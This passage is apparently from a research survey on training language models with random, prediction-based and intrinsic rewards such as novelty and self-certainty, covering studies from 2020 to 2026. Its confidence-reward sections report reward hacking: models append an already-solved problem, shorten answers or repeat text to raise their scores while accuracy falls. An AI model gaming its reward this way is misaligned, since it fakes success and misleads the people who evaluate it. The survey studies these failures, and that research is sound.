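The second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly made arithmetic problems and found steady improvement only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that memorisation does not explain its results, because its training problems do not appear among Qwen's listed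 sources. It argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's responses are.

The third explanation is that stronger models gain more from random rewards, whatever their family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that training with random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has. In its experiments, OLMo-2 received rewards by coin toss for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

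Something similar may have happened in ALFWorld, since every prompt asked the model to reason step by step about the effect of an action. Clipping is a less likely cause there, because it matters when a program makes several updates from the same attempts, and Che and colleagues' settings allowed only one. Their reward training included a small term that favours varied output regardless of the reward, which could have helped the agents escape loops. This term cannot be the whole explanation, because the self-distilled agents trained without it and also looped less.

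### How far the audit reaches

Che and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models of one size, so it is unclear whether coin flips would help other model families as much. The main comparison is also weaker than it looks, in both environments. In ALFWorld, true targets made predictions only 4 points more accurate than coin flips did, so the experiment could show little about the value of accurate prediction. In ScienceWorld, true targets made predictions far more accurate, but no version succeeded in more than 2% of single attempts.

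The mismatched targets also carried information. They were real observations from the same environment, so a model that learns to match them can still pick up the environment's vocabulary and typical events. A test by Che and colleagues suggests this too. When they shuffled the scores among the eight attempts at each step, so that a score no longer depended on its own prediction, pass@64 fell from 83.2% to 75.5% with mismatched targets and from 83.9% to 71.5% with true ones.

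Neither shuffled scores nor coin flips show which attempt was better, but they led to pass@64 results as far apart as 71.5% and 87.2%. Coin flips give nearly every group of eight both winners and losers, which leads to more updates and may explain the gap. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. The paper's error ranges cover variation between tasks but not between runs, so the smaller differences in the table deserve caution.

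The experiment casts doubt on any claim that rests only on a comparison before and after training, including the Qwen Team's explanation of its results. But it did not test the Qwen Team's method, Zhang and colleagues' warm-up or self-reflection, or the accounts that Cai and colleagues' agents learn to write. It also did not test the methods that add a prediction loss to reward training, such as those of Lu and colleagues and Ran and colleagues.

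Lu and colleagues' comparison with shuffled results is the closest equivalent of this test for an added loss, but it had the opposite outcome. One likely reason is the baseline. Che and colleagues compared their agents with an untrained model that wasted most of its steps, so almost any training could help. Lu and colleagues' agents were all trained on task reward as well, so they had already learned to write usable commands and avoid loops. The further gains from true results over shuffled ones, 5.7 points in ALFWorld and 7.4 in WebShop, are more likely to reflect knowledge of the environment.

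Neither group ran its control in a new environment. Lu and colleagues' agent did better in WebShop after learning to predict the results of its actions in ALFWorld, but they did not report a WebShop score for an agent trained on shuffled results. Che and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same environments throughout.

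## Rewards the learner gives itself for novelty or confidence

Rewarding an agent for correct predictions requires something outside the agent to check them against, but some intrinsic rewards need no such check. For example, an agent can be rewarded for an observation unlike those in its memory, and a language model can be rewarded for an answer it is confident in. Novelty rewards have helped agents explore and, in one case, discover the words they needed. A small model rewarded for confidence did nearly as well at mathematics as when it was trained with correct answers. In most experiments, though, models got worse as training on confidence continued.

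### Learning a name from one example

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to learn an object's name from hearing it once. Each episode took place in a simulated room with three objects. In the first phase, the agent explored, and when it looked directly at an object, the environment gave it a sentence such as "This is a dax". In the second, the environment moved everything to new places and told the agent to pick up, for example, a dax. Lifting the right object earned a reward of 1, and lifting a wrong one ended the episode. The environment assigned the nonsense names at random in each episode, so the agent could not reuse their meanings from earlier ones.

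Like Liu and colleagues' agent with its sign, this agent can't learn to use the names until it has explored, and exploring doesn't earn it more reward until it can use them. An agent that ignores the names and lifts an object at random succeeds a third of the time. Hill and colleagues therefore normally added a small hand-designed reward of 0.1 for visiting each object in the first phase.

They compared four kinds of memory, each with and without an added objective that trained the agent to reconstruct what it saw and read. The table shows success on the training task after a billion steps, with the hand-made reward included.

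| Memory | Reward only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a running summary of the episode) | 33% | 61% |
| DNC (stores image and text mixed together) | 34% | 64% |
| Transformer | 32% | 98% |
| DCEM (stores image and text separately) | 33% | 98% |

With reward only, no agent did better than chance. Adding reconstruction made the task learnable, but it worked reliably with only two types of memory, dual-coding episodic memory (DCEM) and a transformer. DCEM stores each image under the text that came with it, so an agent told to pick up a dax can look up the moment when it read "dax" and retrieve what it saw then. A transformer can learn to do the same.

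### A reward for new words

Hill and colleagues then removed the hand-made reward and used novelty instead. They adapted an existing algorithm, Never Give Up, which compares each new observation with its nearest matches in memory and pays

$$r^{\text{novel}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i k_i}+c}.$$

The value $k_i$ is close to 1 if memory $i$ closely resembles the observation and close to 0 if it does not, and $c$ is a constant. Ignoring $c$, the reward is about 1 for an observation with one close match and about a third for an observation with nine. Beyond a set number of close matches, the reward is zero.

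Because DCEM keeps text and images apart, the researchers could measure the novelty of each separately and add both to the task reward:

$$r=r^{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{lang}}\,r^{\text{novel}}_{\text{lang}}+\lambda_{\text{im}}\,r^{\text{novel}}_{\text{im}}.$$

The weight on novel text, $\lambda_{\text{lang}}$, was 0.001 and the weight on novel images, $\lambda_{\text{im}}$, was 0.00003, so novel text counted about 33 times as much as a novel image. The view changes whenever the agent turns its head, but new text appears only when the agent looks at an object it has not yet examined. A reward for new text therefore works much like the hand-made reward for visiting objects.

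The DCEM agent solved the task with these rewards, but an agent with the DNC memory did not. Hill and colleagues suggest that new names were harder to detect because the DNC mixes image and text. They may be right, but the DNC agent averaged only 64% even with the hand-made reward, so its memory may have been unsuited to the task.

The paper also includes tests of transfer. An agent trained with 20 objects could learn the names of ten unfamiliar ones and pick them up almost perfectly, while one that saw the same three objects in every episode did much worse. Agents trained with three objects per room succeeded about 70% of the time with five and 50% with eight. Another agent, which had practised lifting newly named objects and putting familiar ones in places, did well above chance when told to put a newly named object on a bed or in a box. But all these agents were trained with the hand-made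 reward. Hill and colleagues tested the novelty reward only on the training task.

### Describing a scene to judge whether it is new

An agent that seeks new images can get stuck watching television static, because static never looks the same twice. A person would describe every frame the same way, as "a TV with no signal". *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for measuring novelty through language. In the paper's experiments, the descriptions served only to calculate the intrinsic reward during training and were never given to the agent's policy.

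In one study, agents had to lift objects, put them in places, or find a toy in a house of several rooms. The researchers rewarded them for novelty, which they measured with models trained on captioned photographs. These models gave similar representations to scenes that people would describe similarly. Agents with this reward needed 18% to 70% less training than agents with the usual image-based novelty reward. They also covered twice the area in a simulated city where their only task was to explore.

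A network learned to caption what an agent saw, and the agent earned a higher reward when the network predicted the correct caption poorly. A control experiment tested whether the captions' meaning mattered by using a fixed random rule to assign captions to images based on their visual features. This kept each caption about as common as before but broke its link with the scene. An agent trained with these captions still learned to lift objects, and did so faster than one rewarded for image novelty. However, it failed at the putting and finding tasks, which the agent with true captions learned.

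Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, worked with simpler grid games that print messages such as "You kill the minotaur!" They started from two existing exploration methods and made a language version of each. The language version of NovelD adds a reward for new messages to the reward for new places:

$$r_t=\text{novelty gain}(s_t,s_{t-1})+\lambda_\ell\,\text{novelty gain}(\ell_t,\ell_{t-1}),$$

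where $s$ is the state of the game and $\ell$ the message. The novelty gain is how much newer the present state or message is than the one before, or zero if it is not newer. The agent collects it only the first time in an episode. In the language version of AMIGo, a teacher network picks messages as goals for the agent and sets harder ones as it improves. In one game the goals progressed from opening a door to picking up a key, and finally to picking up the ball that completed the task.

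Averaged over 13 tasks, the language version of AMIGo scored 47% higher than the original, and the language version of NovelD scored 85% higher than its original. A fixed reward for every message did not work because most messages were irrelevant to the task. In the grid world MiniGrid, for example, an agent needed only 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages.

Mu and colleagues then replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" might become 1 and "go to the blue door" 2. This made no significant difference for NovelD, but AMIGo did 32% better with the words than with the numbers. The numbers still group situations the same way the messages did, while Tam and colleagues' shuffled captions do not. Most of the benefit in these games seems to have come from that grouping, which an agent can exploit without understanding the words. In MiniGrid, the NovelD agent's policy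 did not receive the messages at all.

The two 2022 studies measured how well agents explored and learned their training tasks. Mu and colleagues state that generalising to new instructions was not their main concern. None of the three novelty studies tested whether agents trained with a novelty reward followed unpractised instructions better than agents trained without one. The studies give good evidence that a novelty reward can help agents learn tasks they would otherwise fail to learn, but no direct evidence that it improves transfer.

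### Paying a model for confidence

A language model answering a mathematics problem has no room to explore, but it does produce a probability for every possible next token. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, turned these probabilities into a reward. Their method, Intuitor, scores a response $y$ to a problem $x$ by its self-certainty:

$$u(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

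where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is zero when the model has no preference at all and rises as it concentrates on a few tokens.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25% each give a score of 0. Giving one token 70% and the others 10% each raises the score to 0.43, and giving one token 97% and the others 1% each raises it to 2.08. The score would be the same if the 97% went to a wrong token.

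Self-certainty replaces the reward for a correct answer. The model writes seven responses to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Unlike a reward for correct answers, self-certainty produces an update even when all seven responses are wrong, because their scores almost always differ, though the update may not be useful.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. In the table, MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests predicting a program's output. The training included neither of the last two tasks.

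| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding models for self-certainty led to slightly lower mathematics scores than rewarding correct answers, but clearly higher programming scores. The training problems and method were the same, so the difference came from the reward. The researchers noticed that models trained on self-certainty often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code, and suggest that this helped. Results were less consistent for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 9.9% on LiveCodeBench after training on self-certainty and 5.6% after training on correct answers, but 29.6%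 and 32.8% respectively on CRUXEval.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the self-certainty reward can fail when a frozen copy of the original model calculates the scores. Around the 100th update, the model in training began adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. The failure did not occur during the experiment when the model in training calculated the scores itself.

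### How confidence can rise while accuracy falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what such rewards do mathematically. Their main theorem concerns the reward for agreeing with the model's most common answer. Let $p$ be the probability of that answer. If one round of training reached the best possible policy for its reward, the probability would become

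$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Over many rounds $p$ approaches 1, and the model always gives the answer it favoured at the start. The researchers extend the argument to rewards for confidence.

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and that $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2. The more common answer's share rises to 75% after one round of training and 86% after two. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 86% if that answer is right, but falls from 40% to 14% if the other one is. The reward is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether accuracy is rising or falling.

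In one experiment, He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, 100 times each. After training, the model's preferred answer had switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong.

The theorem does not fully explain why models end up worse than they began. It assumes that a model's most likely answers never change. The model's accuracy would then end at the level it originally reached by majority vote, which is usually higher than its accuracy on single attempts. The experiments suggest that models collapse because they learn shortcuts to the reward. One reward multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003, so the model learned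 to write very short answers. Other rewards average the certainty over the response, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Models rewarded for self-certainty or majority agreement declined more slowly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that even the early improvement can come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with confidence as the reward and tested it on the MATH500 problems. Over the first 20 updates, the number of correct answers in the requested format rose from 260 to 288, while the number of correct answers in any format barely changed, from 291 to 289.

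By update 40, accuracy had fallen, whether measured by the paper's total of 235 correct answers or by the separate counts in the same table, which add up to 261. The model also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first stops a model from hesitating too much and then makes it overconfident in its first idea.

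### When the decline begins

The decline began at very different points in training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most models improved for about 20 updates and then got worse, although a Qwen model specialised in mathematics kept improving. In a study by He and colleagues, performance eventually declined with nearly all the rewards and settings they tuned. With the most stable combination, performance collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through some 17,000 problems.

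Intuitor's 3-billion-parameter model may have peaked early in training. After ten updates, it scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final scores of 61.2% and 79.2%. The version trained on correct answers improved on both tests after that point.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues, a group that included two of Intuitor's developers, tested such rewards on programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (June 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 problems and compared four measures of confidence with a reward for passing test cases. With the test-case reward, the model reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 updates. With self-certainty, it peaked at 15.2% around update 50 and fell to 9.3% by update 200. With one of the other confidence measures, it briefly did better than with the test-case reward, reaching 16.6% after 30 updates, but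 then declined as well.

With each of the four confidence rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer by update 100, compared with about 5,300 with test-case rewards. In some longer runs, responses instead grew until they hit the length limit. Confidence had been useful as a reward because it was somewhat higher for correct programs, but training raised it for correct and incorrect programs alike and narrowed the difference.

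A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the decline but did not stop it. Training on confidence first also did not improve the results of later training on test cases. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to test cases after 50 updates, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as with test cases from the beginning. When they switched after 105 updates, it reached only 12.0%. With another of the measures, switching late did almost no harm.

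The two studies reached different results with small sets of problems. He and colleagues found that models trained on few problems avoided collapse, and they recommend confidence rewards for adapting a model to the particular problems it has to solve. Jin and colleagues tried this with 279 programming problems. The decline was slower, but rewarding self-certainty still lowered accuracy on those same problems from 16% to 10%.

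Qwen3-4B was the exception to this pattern in Jin and colleagues' study. It scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench after training on self-certainty and 34.6% after training with test cases, and the self-certainty version kept this lead until the experiment ended at update 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%. A stronger starting model may benefit more from self-certainty training because its confident answers are more often right, but one exception is not enough to establish that.

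### Confidence and unfamiliar tasks

Jin and colleagues also tested their programming models on competition mathematics, which none of the training had covered, and confidence rewards showed no advantage over test cases. In runs that allowed longer responses, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% after training with test cases and 27.5% after training with random rewards. It scored below 27.5% with each of the four confidence rewards. Qwen3-4B scored 62.9% with self-certainty and 64.7% with test cases.

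He and colleagues report transfer on a much smaller scale. They trained a model on six mathematics problems, one at a time, although its most confident answers to them were mostly wrong. The model then solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong. The researchers already knew that confidence led to the right answer on those two, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems in general.

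The main evidence on everyday requests is Intuitor's score on AlpacaEval. Training on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 3.7% to 7.1%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 6.9%. The gap between the two methods amounts to one or two requests. Skill carried over from mathematics to everyday requests, but hardly more with self-certainty than with a task reward.

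Part of that gain probably came from learning to respond properly, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards did little for models that could already follow instructions. When they blended the weights of an original model with those of its instruction-trained version, a share of only 20% from the instruction-trained version removed nearly all the benefit of these rewards.

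The best evidence that an intrinsic reward improves transfer is Intuitor's gain on LiveCodeBench, but that gain was in two small models and on programming tasks. No study has yet shown that rewarding novelty or confidence helps a learner with new uses of ordinary language more than a task reward does.
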